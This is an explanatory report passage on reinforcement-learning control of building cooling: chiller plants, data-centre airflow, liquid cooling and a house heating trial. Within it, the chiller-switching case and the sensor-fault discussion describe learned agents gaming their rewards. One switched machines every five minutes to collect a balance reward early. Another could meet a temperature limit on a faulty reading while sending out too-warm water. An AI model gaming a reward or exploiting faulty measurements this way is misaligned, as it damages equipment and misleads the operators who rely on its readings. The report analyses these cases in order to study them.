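Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineers' knowledge and past data to set the number of chillers running, and the learned model chose the rest of the agent's 12 outputs. Frequent starts and stops wear chillers out, so one constraint allowed them to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. Deciding whether to stop a chiller therefore required predicting whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but the agent's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

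The chillers' starting order was an even slower decision. The plant could change it only every few weeks and had to share running hours fairly between the machines over that time. The team left it out of the agent's control altogether. Conventional rules therefore still governed the choices where delayed effects matter most, although such effects are often the main argument for using RL over simpler optimisation.

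In a simulation by an overlapping DeepMind team, one learned agent handled this choice badly. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to run two chillers over 12-hour episodes. The reward favoured low energy use, acceptable temperatures and equal use of both machines. The team wanted the agents to run one chiller for a few hours and then change to the other. But the balance part of the reward stayed at zero until both chillers had run, and one agent learned to collect it early by switching the chillers on and off every five minutes. This earned a higher total reward than the better-behaved alternative, although it would have damaged the chillers in a real plant.

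The alternative had two learned levels. The upper one chose which chillers to run, and could then let the lower one control temperatures for between five minutes and four hours. This agent kept each chiller running for hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the one that switched constantly. Its structure resembles BCOOLER's, but with a learned upper level instead of hand-written rules. Splitting the decision by timescale doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour, however. A third design, whose upper level could act once an hour, sometimes turned off both chillers to save energy and let the temperature go outside its limits. Wong and colleagues had not tested any of these agents in a real facility, though they say the behaviour of agents in their live work motivated the study.

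### Handing the plant back

The rule-based controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations at any time, but the building management system applied them only after an operator flipped a switch to allow AI control.

Control could return automatically to the old rules if a constraint was breached by more than a tolerable amount, or if the controller produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The empty list of candidates described above was therefore inconvenient but not dangerous, since the plant kept running under the old rules. The response to a breach came only after a reading had already gone too far, and it depended on that reading being correct.

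Staff at DeepMind, Google or Trane could also switch the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Someone at Trane then had to switch it back on. Luo and colleagues don't say explicitly whether this was also required after an automatic hand-back. The arrangement broadly follows the one Gamble and Gao described for Google's data centres.

The engineers noticed some data problems only when an unexpected hand-back ended the agent's control of the plant. The paper doesn't report how many hand-backs there were or how long they lasted, so it is hard to judge how much the agent's reliability depended on people watching it.

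### Three months of alternating days

The test at each site lasted three months. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated days so that both would run in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Because a building stores heat and cold, one controller's actions can affect the start of the other's day, so the team excluded data from the two hours after each handover.

It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the two controllers only within each group. The final figure is an average weighted by the time spent in each group. For example, if the agent saved 5% in conditions that made up 60% of the hours and 20% in the other 40%, the overall saving would be 11%.

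On this measure, BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. These savings are substantial, especially as the rules were already better than those at most plants, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for AI. Savings at an average plant might be larger, as Luo and colleagues suggest, but tuning the rules would achieve part of that gain without any AI.

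The percentages refer to the chiller plant's energy use, not the whole building's. The reward didn't include the fans that blow air through the building, which may use more energy when the water is warmer. If they did, the net saving was smaller.

Some of the savings came from the condenser-water setpoint. The old controller kept it the same across the comparable conditions the engineers examined, while the agent usually set it lower. The cooling towers then used more power and the chillers used less, and the plant used less power overall. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high demand, the machines run close to their maximum, which probably leaves fewer useful choices.

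At one site the cumulative savings grew over the test, which ran from July to November 2021 with a pause in August. Learning may have contributed to this growth, but so may the software fixes made during those months and the more favourable autumn weather, and the engineers could not test these explanations separately. They also did not have time to run two versions side by side for long enough to measure the effect of any particular fix. The tests did not cover every season, and the most important gap is the height of summer at full load, when the agent's advantage seems to have been smallest.

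Both controllers broke observation constraints. In one test, BCOOLER met them most of the time, at a rate similar to the old controller's. Some breaches occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team worked with Trane to correct those limits. This comparison supports the claim that the agent did not achieve its savings by making comfort worse. It is weaker evidence about rare, severe events, because an average rate doesn't show whether there were many trivial breaches or a few serious ones.

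In this report's terms, the tests were closed-loop field trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced research on a different approach, a model predictive controller that uses a learned model of the building. The controller saved up to 19% in early testing. The company called the work exploratory and said field trials would come next. The announcement doesn't mention BCOOLER.

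### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

The most instructive thing the agent learned involved a faulty temperature sensor. Each chiller's local controller holds its setpoint using a sensor that measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. A separate sensor measures the temperature in the common pipe that supplies the building, and the 45°F limit applied to this reading. With one chiller running, the two sensors should nearly agree, but the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a supply reading of only 43°F.

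To save compressor energy, the agent raised the supply temperature as far as the limit allowed. It set the chiller to 47°F, and the supply sensor then read 45°F, exactly at the limit. An engineer who trusted the chiller's own display would have stopped at 45°F, causing two degrees of unnecessary cooling.

Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, and it was one if the supply sensor was right. But a difference between two thermometers doesn't reveal which one is wrong. The agent would have seen the same numbers, and could have learned the same setpoint, in either of these cases:

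| Faulty sensor | Chiller reading | Supply reading | True water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
| Supply sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the first case the agent saves energy and stays within the limit. In the second it sends the building water that is too warm, while every recorded constraint looks satisfied. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the agent's task was only to keep a reading below 45°F.

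*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses the theory behind this practical problem. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that no agent can reliably do well when no form of corruption can be ruled out, because for every world with accurate readings there is another with identical readings and the opposite true rewards. The theorem concerns rewards rather than limits, and engineers can usually rule out most of the possibilities it allows. Its conclusion still holds for two thermometers, since more data from the same pair won't show which is accurate.

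A technician could check which sensor is wrong by putting a reference thermometer in the common pipe or by comparing the supply sensor with the plant's other chillers, each running alone. If they all read 2°F above the supply sensor, the supply sensor is probably wrong, whereas a disagreement with just one chiller suggests that chiller's sensor is at fault.

Software can make similar comparisons continuously. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference*, simulated an office in Chicago and added a constant error to one sensor at noon. From 12:30, their program estimated the error from past data and the other sensors, then corrected the reading before the controller used it. The correction reduced energy use by 2.98% when the fault was in a room thermostat and by 3.72% when it was in a supply-air sensor.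 The method needs data from when the sensors were working correctly. Engineers can check its estimate of the error, whereas BCOOLER's correction was implicit in the weights of ten networks.

Energy results alone can't distinguish a correction from an exploited fault, because both appear as savings. If the supply sensor reads too low, for example, the agent runs the water warmer than permitted and appears more efficient. If the sensor reads too high, the agent overcools the water, and the wasted energy may prompt someone to investigate.

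Even if the agent correctly learns to compensate for a sensor error, that correction can become outdated. Sensors drift, and the test sites' records include a large jump where technicians had recalibrated the chillers' thermometers. After recalibration, a 47°F setpoint does produce 47°F water. Daily retraining would add the new readings, but the older ones would still outnumber them, so the agent might keep compensating for an error that no longer existed.

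## How controllers learn when mistakes on the live system are costly

BCOOLER learned partly by experimenting on the plants it was running, and its team retrained it daily on the results. Data-centre operators have reason to be wary of months of such experiments, because a shortage of cold air can slow or damage servers. Three data-centre systems, which control the air that reaches the servers rather than the chillers, learned in other ways. Google limited live experiments to a few hours, Meta ran them in a simulator, and a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing used old records.

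| System | Source of experience | What it sets | Reported time in live control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Three hours of small random changes | Fan speed and water valve of dozens of cooling units | About a day per version |
| Meta | Physics simulator, starting from recorded conditions | One airflow setpoint | Since 2021 |
| Tsinghua | 15 to 20 months of logs | Fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units per room | Over 2,000 hours |

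### Three hours of random changes on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on the server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air-handling units cooled the floor, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. A separate PID loop ran each unit, so some units could end up doing little while others worked at full capacity. The experimental controller replaced these loops and set all the fans and valves together every 30 seconds.

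It began with a model in which nothing it did had any effect. To learn the real effects, it moved each fan and valve at random within fixed bounds:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_t + v)\bigr), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Here $u_t$ is the current command, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest permitted values, and $\Delta$ is the largest change allowed in one step. Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 60% of full speed and change by at most 5 points per step. If it is at 58% and the random draw is +4, it goes only to 60%, because 62% is above the limit. The team took the ranges from past operation and capped the step size because large jumps may wear out the hardware.

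Both limits are action constraints. The random walk does not respond to temperature, so the servers' safety depended on the ranges being narrow enough. Moving each unit independently probably also helped, since dozens of fans are very unlikely to drift to their minimum at once. For a site with no past data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

Three hours contain only 360 steps, which is very little data for so many machines. The team coped by using a simple linear model:

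$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C d_{t-1}$$

The next sensor readings $x_t$ are a weighted sum of the readings and commands from the previous two and a half minutes, plus outside influences $d$ (the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water). Training finds the weights in $A$, $B$ and $C$. The team greatly reduced the number of weights to learn by assuming that each cold-aisle temperature depends on at most the six nearest units and that identical parts of the floor share the same weights.

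The controller then used the model for model predictive control (MPC), planning commands that would keep temperatures and air pressures near their targets with the least fan and valve use. Commands still had to stay within their limits, but a temperature above its target only added a penalty to the plan's score.

#### Whether the experiments were worth the risk

The team built two other models for comparison. One learned from a week of records from the PID loops, 56 times as much data. The other learned from three hours in which the controller always did what looked best at the time and never deliberately experimented. Each model controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. The team then compared them over the times when temperature and pressure were close to target, using a score that combines fan power and water use, where lower is better. The model trained on random exploration scored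 110, the one trained on old records 118, and the one trained without experiments 140.

Exploration was also cheapest in all four combinations of server load and water temperature. But its lead over the old records is fragile. When off-target readings were included, the two averages were 115.9 and 116.6, and the clearer difference was that the model trained on old records held its targets less well. This is probably because the PID loops kept the air a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water temperature, so a model could learn that relationship and ignore the valves. BCOOLER's early networks had the same problem.

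The team's main comparison was between one day of the new controller and a week of the PID loops. The new controller's score, which it was designed to minimise, was 18% lower overall. It was 31% lower with warm water and heavily loaded servers, but 12% higher with cool water and light loads. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the overall result as a 17.9% cost reduction, but the score squares fan and valve settings and so exaggerates differences at high settings. In money, the saving was 6%. A version that controlled cold-aisle temperature directly saved 9.3%, from which the team estimated that the method could save about 9% of server-floor cooling costs, excluding the chillers.

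A model learned from three hours of data reflects only the conditions during those hours. Its linear approximation may fail in a heatwave or after a large change in server load, and the controller would then base its plans on wrong predictions. Lazic and colleagues partly addressed this by updating the model whenever a prediction error was more than twice its usual size. They acknowledge that long-term operation may need new rounds of exploration, which they did not test.

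### Meta's simulator

Most of Meta's existing data centres draw in outside air, mix it with warm server exhaust in cold weather, and spray water into it when it is too hot or dry. Fans then push it down to the servers. The air must stay between 65 and 85°F (18 and 30°C) and between 13% and 80% relative humidity. Conventional control loops still regulate temperature and humidity, and the RL agent sets only the airflow.

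The old rule set airflow using a simple formula based on a few readings, such as server load and cold-aisle temperature. Too little air lets hot exhaust leak back into the cold aisle, while too much wastes fan energy and, in hot or dry weather, water.

Meta's simulator calculates these effects from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Training starts from a real state in the sensor records. The software samples several possible actions, the simulator predicts the next state and the reward for each, and the best pairs of state and action go into a new training set for the policy. In an invented example, the software tries airflows of 80, 90 and 100 units for a recorded July afternoon. At 80 the cold aisle gets too warm, and at 100 the fans use more energy than necessary, so 90 goes into the training set as the best action for that afternoon. After training on many such cases,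 the policy can choose an airflow directly from sensor readings, without searching through candidates at every decision as BCOOLER does.

Meta calls this approach offline because the agent trains away from the live plant. The agent tries new actions in simulation, so this is not offline RL in this report's sense. Simulation lets Meta train controllers for weather that a site has never recorded and for new data centres that have no records.

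In 2021 Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region in which the agent directly controlled the airflow setpoint. Over roughly the next two years, supply-fan energy fell by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. The change in airflow may have been modest, because if fan power rises with the cube of speed, a 20% energy cut requires only about 7% less airflow. In its account, Meta does not explain how it adjusted these averages for weather and server load.

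In August 2026 Meta stated that the method had since spread to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet and was no longer an experiment. This is one of the clearest cases of a large operator adopting RL for routine cooling. Meta repeated the savings from the pilot but gave no fleet-wide savings figure or number of sites.

The weak point of this method is the simulator. An agent searching for the lowest airflow will favour situations in which the simulator is too optimistic, for instance because it omits a gap in the barrier between a hot and a cold aisle. The Tsinghua team argues that server-room simulators are hard to calibrate, never match the real room closely enough, and have led to hardly any successful deployments. Meta's system is a counterexample, although it had an easier task. It chooses one number rather than 22, and Meta can probably reuse much of the simulator because many of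 its buildings share a design.

### Learning only from the old controller's records

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tsinghua system, which the team tested during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. The team had about 180,000 records from one room and 140,000 from the other, taken every five minutes. PID loops ran the cooling units throughout the recording period, and staff seldom changed the loops' temperature targets, so the records cover a narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings.

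Learning only from old records is dangerous for ordinary RL. The agent estimates the value of every action, including those absent from the records, and some of these estimates will be too high by chance. On a live system, the agent would try such an action, get a worse result than predicted, and correct its estimate. An agent with only old records cannot make that correction, so training leads it to favour actions it has overestimated.

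#### How the training discourages unfamiliar actions

Zhan and colleagues train the policy $\pi$ with an objective that, in simplified notation, reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Bigl[\lambda\, Q\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr) - \bigl(\pi(s)-a\bigr)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of records, and $Q$ is the estimated long-term reward. The squared term penalises the policy for departing from $a$, the action the old controller took in the same situation. If the old controller ran a fan at 70% and the policy proposes 60%, the penalty is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A proposal of 40% is three times as far from 70%, so its penalty is nine times as large. $\lambda$ sets how much weight predicted reward has relative to this penalty. Raising it, up to a point, increased the savings.

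Staying close to the old controller also limits how much the policy can improve on it. The last term, $\ell_{\text{sym}}$, is meant to allow larger departures where they make physical sense. The team trained one model to predict how the room changes over the next five minutes and another to predict the same change backwards. If the first predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.4°C, the second should predict that it cools by 0.4°C on the way back. This property, which the team calls time-reversal symmetry, requires only that the two models describe the same step consistently, not that hot and cold air can unmix. The term penalises actions on which the models disagree. BCOOLER similarly used disagreement between ten networks, but it checked every live decision, whereas the Tsinghua team applies its penalty only in training.

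The model also has the room's layout built in. Each sensor connects to neighbouring sensors and nearby cooling units, so the network doesn't have to learn from scratch which fan affects which aisle. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticises research in this field for rarely connecting better predictions with energy savings. Zhan and colleagues tested the symmetry term for its effect on both prediction and energy use. Without it, a model trained on one server room's records predicted less accurately, and a policy running a small test installation used more cooling energy.

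The reward may explain part of the success. It subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, so the agent gets the fans' energy use from a formula and needs the records only to learn about temperature, while BCOOLER had to learn about both from data.

#### What stood between the policy and the servers

The policy set fan speeds and valve openings on the cooling units without a PID loop in between. Temperature limits appear only in the reward. For each cold-aisle sensor, the penalty is $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the threshold. It is about 0.05 when the air is 3°C below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 when it is 3°C above. The penalty grows as the air warms, but it does not rule out temperatures above the threshold. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not be enough under unusual conditions.

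The team also reduced risk by introducing the system in stages. It inspected the policy's proposed commands before letting any take effect. At first the operator allowed the policy to control only four cooling units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest and could have made up for some mistakes. The team then moved to six units and finally to all ten or eleven.

The software also averages each command with the four before it, which prevents sudden swings but slows the response to real changes, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the policy has been setting the fan speed to 40% and a jump in server load makes it raise the setting to 90%. The fan goes to 50%, then 60, 70 and 80, and reaches 90% only 20 minutes after the first change. That delay may be acceptable in a large room full of air, but it might not be for equipment that heats up faster.

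#### A 14 to 21% saving on a small part of the energy bill

The team divided the cooling units' energy by the servers' energy. Under PID control, this ratio was 4.3 to 4.4% in one room and 6.0% in the other. Under the learned policy, it fell to 3.4 to 3.7% in the first room and 4.9 to 5.2% in the second. The paper reports these reductions, of 14 to 21%, as savings in the data centre's cooling system. They exclude the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, and equal roughly 1% of the energy the servers used.

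The policy usually slowed the fans and opened the water valves wider, which could have shifted some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant. In two before-and-after tests, the water pumps' speed and the water temperature stayed about the same, which suggests little shifted. But the team did not measure the chillers' energy use, and two rooms may be too small a share of a large site for any effect to show.

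The largest savings, 20 and 21%, come from comparing one or two days under the policy in autumn with a few hours under PID control in May. In a longer, more convincing test, the policy ran four units for 14 days in June 2024 and the PID loops ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

Zhan and colleagues report no breach of the 25°C cold-aisle limit in more than 2,000 hours. If breaches occurred randomly at a steady rate, that record would still be compatible with about one every four weeks. The record is good evidence that the policy was safe in ordinary operation, but it can't show how the policy would handle a failed cooling unit in a heatwave.

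The team also built a test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where it could take more risks, and lowered the temperature limit to 22°C. Two of the rival RL methods broke the limit unacceptably often. One normally learns by interacting with a simulator but here had only recorded data. The other, conservative Q-learning, is a standard offline method designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, so general caution was not enough. The Tsinghua policy never broke the limit and used less energy than Google's 2018 method. This doesn't show which is better on a real server floor, because much of the Google controller's advantage came from coordinating dozens of units and the test installation had only one.

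The Google and Tsinghua results leave open whether live experiments are necessary, and nobody has tried both methods in the same room. A controller trained on a week of PID records performed poorly at Google, while 15 to 20 months of such records were enough in China. The longer records probably covered more varied conditions, and the Tsinghua model had much more physical structure built in.

### A 2026 result from a small data centre

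FLUIX AI (2026), a San Francisco start-up, reports a more recent case from TenHats, a 2-megawatt data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee. Its software combines physical models, records of human operators' actions and deep RL, which uses large neural networks. The company says the software learned the site's behaviour in under two weeks, then controlled the cooling directly for several months within limits the operators set. PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.27, and temperatures and other conditions stayed within the levels promised to customers. TenHats has since contracted to keep the system in continuous control.

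The savings are harder to judge. FLUIX puts them at 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, or about 17 kilowatts, but says this figure is modelled, not metered. If a PUE reduction of 0.09 corresponds to 17 kilowatts, the computing equipment was drawing only about 190 kilowatts, around a tenth of the site's capacity. The company projects that a full site could free as much as 130 kilowatts. But a nearly empty data centre often wastes a larger share of its power on cooling than a full one, so the improvement may shrink as the site fills. FLUIX says tests at full load are still to come.

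### Liquid cooling leaves less time to react

Air cooling is becoming less common in data centres with new AI hardware. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres pump a water-glycol mixture through the servers in a closed loop, so the airflow agent has no equivalent use there. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes its Rubin servers as fully liquid-cooled, whereas earlier models still used air for some components.

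*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that published research on RL has mostly dealt with air cooling. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) instead studied liquid cooling, using a simulated test environment built from a detailed model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They describe RL for liquid cooling as still emerging, with most real systems running on fixed rules. Frontier has around 10,000 separately cooled groups of servers, and a single agent for the whole system failed to learn, so the team trained separate agents for the cooling towers and the server cabinets. In the basic version, the tower agents get a higher reward for using less power. The cabinet agents get a higher reward for keeping servers colder, so their reward does not directly depend on saving energy.

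The main claims about live liquid cooling come from Phaidra (2026), Jim Gao's company. Its RL agent sends setpoints to coolant distribution units, the cabinets of pumps and heat exchangers that supply the server racks. When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. According to Phaidra, a PID loop that measures coolant temperature reacts three to five minutes later. The agent responds in under ten seconds because it also reads the racks' power use, which rises before the coolant temperature does.

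Phaidra tested the agent against well-tuned PID loops on a cluster training language models and on equipment at CoreWeave, a cloud company. Temperature overshoot, the amount by which the coolant briefly exceeds its target, fell by 75 to 80%. In another post, Phaidra reports that overshoot on a 100-megawatt cluster fell from between 3 and 5°C to under 0.5°C. The agents trained first in simulation and kept learning on the live system. Phaidra and CoreWeave are now extending them across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled sites.

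It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from RL, because the agent had power readings that the PID loops, as Phaidra describes them, lacked. A hand-written rule that increases coolant flow whenever rack power jumps might achieve much of the same improvement, but Phaidra does not report a comparison with one.

Steadier temperatures save energy only when operators use them to run warmer coolant, which introduces a new risk. Suppose the coolant must never exceed 45°C. If the PID loops overshoot by 4°C, the operator has to aim for 41°C. An agent that overshoots by only 0.5°C allows a target of 44.5°C, so the chillers do less work. But if the agent fails just as a large job starts, the PID loops take over at 44.5°C and the coolant reaches 48.5°C. To keep the PID loops as a safe fallback, the operator would have to give up some of the energy saving or find a way to cut the servers' power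 quickly.

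## Learned control in occupied buildings, compared with model predictive control

A controller has less information about a home or office than about a data centre. The most important constraint is comfort, which depends on people's clothing, activity and preferences as well as the air temperature. A month of hourly records from a house provides only about 720 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 a month at BCOOLER's chiller plants. Buildings also gain and lose heat differently, so a model of one house may be wrong for the house next door.

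Supporters of RL think this variety favours it, because engineers usually have to model each building by hand for model predictive control (MPC), whereas an RL agent could learn each one from data. A field trial in Indiana tested that argument directly.

### Two controllers in one Indiana house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, by Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, compares the two methods in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette. A heat pump warms the house, with electric resistance heating as a backup. A controller can waste energy by raising the thermostat's setpoint too far at once, because this can switch on the backup, which uses much more electricity for the same heat.

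The MPC controller ran on and off during February and March 2023, and the RL controller ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After the team removed days with missing data or less than 20 hours of operation, 23 days remained for each controller. The baseline was 65 days from the winter of 2022–23, when the occupants controlled the thermostat.

Both controllers made a decision every hour, looked 24 hours ahead, and aimed for 20°C by day and 18°C overnight. They also used the same simple model of the house:

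$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left[q_{\text{heating}} + q_{\text{other}} - \frac{T - T_{out}}{R_{out}} - \frac{T - T_m}{R_m}\right]$$

$T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_{out}$ the outdoor temperature and $T_m$ the temperature of the heavy parts of the building. $R_m$ is the resistance to heat flow between the indoor air and the heavy parts, and $R_{out}$ is the resistance between the indoor and outdoor air. $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. $q_{\text{heating}}$ is the heat from the heating system, and $q_{\text{other}}$ is the heat from the sun, people and appliances. The MPC team estimated $R_{out}$ at 2.04°C per kilowatt, so a house 20°C warmer than the outdoor air would lose about 9.8 kilowatts to it.

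Both controllers could adjust the heat pump's power only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. Each calculated the best power for the next hour, predicted the resulting indoor temperature, and sent that temperature as the setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree. But the controllers measured temperature in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor. The thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had planned, and the RL agent then learned from misleading results.

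### Starting by copying the old controller

The team had planned to use Gnu-RL, an earlier system that imitates a building's existing controller and then improves through experience. The paper says only that "practical limitations" made this unworkable, but the design of the replacement, Ibex-RL, suggests what they were. Gnu-RL's model consists of fitted numbers with no physical meaning, which makes it hard to check, and an engineer has to choose the weights that balance comfort against energy. Ibex-RL uses the physical equation above and learns the weights. INFERLab's *Ibex-RL*, the developers' software page, describes the same two stages of imitation and online learning.

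Ibex-RL contains an MPC planner and uses learning to adjust the planner's model and weights. The trial therefore tested whether an automatically tuned planner beats a hand-tuned one, which is a narrower question than whether RL in general beats MPC.

To initialise the agent, the team used a month of records from November 2023, when the ordinary thermostat was in control. Training adjusted six physical values and three weights together to minimise

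$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\left[(T_{t+1} - \hat{T}_{t+1})^2 + \lambda\,(u_t - \hat{u}_t)^2\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of records, $u$ is the heating power in kilowatts, and the hats mark the agent's own predictions and choices. The first term rewards accurate temperature predictions, and the second rewards copying the old controller. The team chose $\lambda = 1000$, so a power difference of 0.1 kilowatts adds 10 to a record's loss, while a temperature error of 1°C adds only 1.

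This choice prioritised a familiar start over model accuracy. The RL model's average temperature error on validation data was 0.64°C, against 0.41°C for the MPC model. Models trained with some other settings predicted temperature better but seriously underestimated the effect of heating. The team discovered this by simulating an hour at full power, a check much like BCOOLER's unit tests.

The main lesson about safe starts is that building an accurate model and imitating the old controller call for different training records. An accurate model needs records in which the heating varies widely, and the MPC team's data included periods with the temperature turned down. Imitation works best on records of the old controller's normal behaviour, which vary little. Mulayim and colleagues suggest choosing the initial weights by scoring simulated plans instead, which would remove the need to imitate.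 However, the agent had also learned from imitation to avoid backup heat, which the old controller rarely used. Without imitation, engineers might have to add that knowledge by hand.

Once in control, the agent updated its model and weights every midnight. The weights changed sensibly, giving more importance to comfort and keeping the penalty on backup heat well above the one on the heat pump. The model did not improve in the same way, and its value for solar heating became negative, which implies that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues say such errors arose mainly because nobody deliberately varied the heating during the trial.

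Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025) also used imitation to start an agent in a real building. In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, they conclude that imitation makes RL easier to extend to more buildings.

### What the savings figures can support

The two controllers faced different weather, so the team fitted a curve of daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each one and compared the curves over the same temperature range. On this measure, RL used about 22% less energy than the baseline and MPC about 20% less. The 95% confidence interval for RL's saving was 14 to 30%, and MPC's was narrower. These intervals account for uncertainty in the fitted curves but not for other differences between the test periods.

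Both controllers probably saved some energy, but the trial can't show which saved more. Each ran for only 23 days in a single house, so the two-percentage-point gap between them could easily be chance. RL's interval is 16 points wide, and MPC's 20% falls well inside it. The trial doesn't prove the two equal either, since RL's true saving could be several points above or below MPC's.

Some of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The paper's analysis treats the baseline as a constant 21°C, whereas the new controllers aimed for 20°C by day and 18°C at night. When the team compared energy use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 12.7% for MPC and 7.3% for RL. The interval for RL was about −1% to 15%, so it may have saved nothing on this measure. On the central estimates, about two-thirds of RL's saving and over a third of MPC's came from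 the lower indoor temperatures. An ordinary programmable thermostat with the same schedule might have achieved much of that, but the team did not test one.

The comparison also spans two winters, two years apart. The fitted curves adjust for outdoor temperature, but they can't fully account for changes in sunshine, appliances or the occupants' habits.

### Three complaints and five interruptions

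The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the agent was still adjusting its weights and chose low setpoints. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time. Only the first report clearly points to a problem with learning. The other two suggest that the occupants' stated preferences did not fully match what they found comfortable.

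The team also calculated the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), a standard estimate of the share of people who would find the conditions uncomfortable. The average was 7.6% under the baseline, 9.3% under MPC and 14% under RL. Using the thermostat's sensor instead of the return-air sensor lowers RL's figure to 10%, which practitioners usually accept.

The different scores partly reflect how the team set up the controllers. Both penalised each degree-hour away from the target temperature, but MPC recalculated its penalty every 12 hours to keep the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants below 10%, while RL's penalty was fixed. On a cold day, the RL agent chose 19°C instead of 20°C and used 79.4 kWh, while MPC used 85 kWh on a similar day. A higher fixed penalty might have produced a warmer house and a smaller saving.

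Failures in outside data services or the measurement system interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took half a day to two days. A failed connection can also corrupt what an agent learns. If the agent sends a setpoint of 20°C but the thermostat never receives it and the house stays at 18°C, the agent may learn that a 20°C setpoint has no effect. The team recommends reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on the result.

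### How much other evidence exists

Before this trial, all the published RL field tests in homes that the team knew of added up to 43 days:

| Trial | Days | What the agent controlled | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, Belgium, 2016 | 3 | Air conditioning on or off | Better use of solar power |
| Knoxville, Tennessee, 2020 | 5 | High or low thermostat setpoints | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
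| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | 5 | Heating valve | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2025 | 30 | Valves for heated ceiling panels | 26–32% less energy |

The last three agents trained in a simulator first. According to Mulayim and colleagues, the Leuven agent learned directly from 15 days of interaction. This makes it an exception to Khabbazi and colleagues' statement that every RL field paper they reviewed used a simulator. The two longest home trials, in Dübendorf and Indiana, ran during the heating season, so neither shows how an agent performs over a full year.

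Commercial buildings have longer records. In a three-storey building in Nashville, an RL controller ran for 365 days and cut energy use by 13.1 to 14.3% compared with the measured baseline. This is one of the strongest results in the review because it covers every season. In a 49-day office trial in Dübendorf, energy use stayed about the same, but violations of the temperature limits fell by 68% compared with a simulated baseline.

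*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports a less successful trial in a test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The room was set up as a 60-square-metre office, with heated mannequins at six desks and carbon dioxide released to imitate breathing. The agent ran for nine days and a rule-based controller for 22. The agent kept conditions comfortable in some situations but not in others.

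The team attributes some of the difficulty to the algorithm, a deep Q-network, which estimates a separate value for every possible action. Continuous controls such as fan speed must therefore be divided into steps, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In later simulations, an algorithm that chose continuous values directly gave better comfort, used less energy and changed its commands less erratically. RL methods differ enough that the failure of one is little evidence of how others will perform.

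An earlier trial in a commercial test building compared RL with a form of predictive control. Mulayim and colleagues report savings of 48% for RL and just over 50% for the predictive controller, whose performance depended on the structure of its model. Communication errors, rather than the algorithms, often caused the failures.

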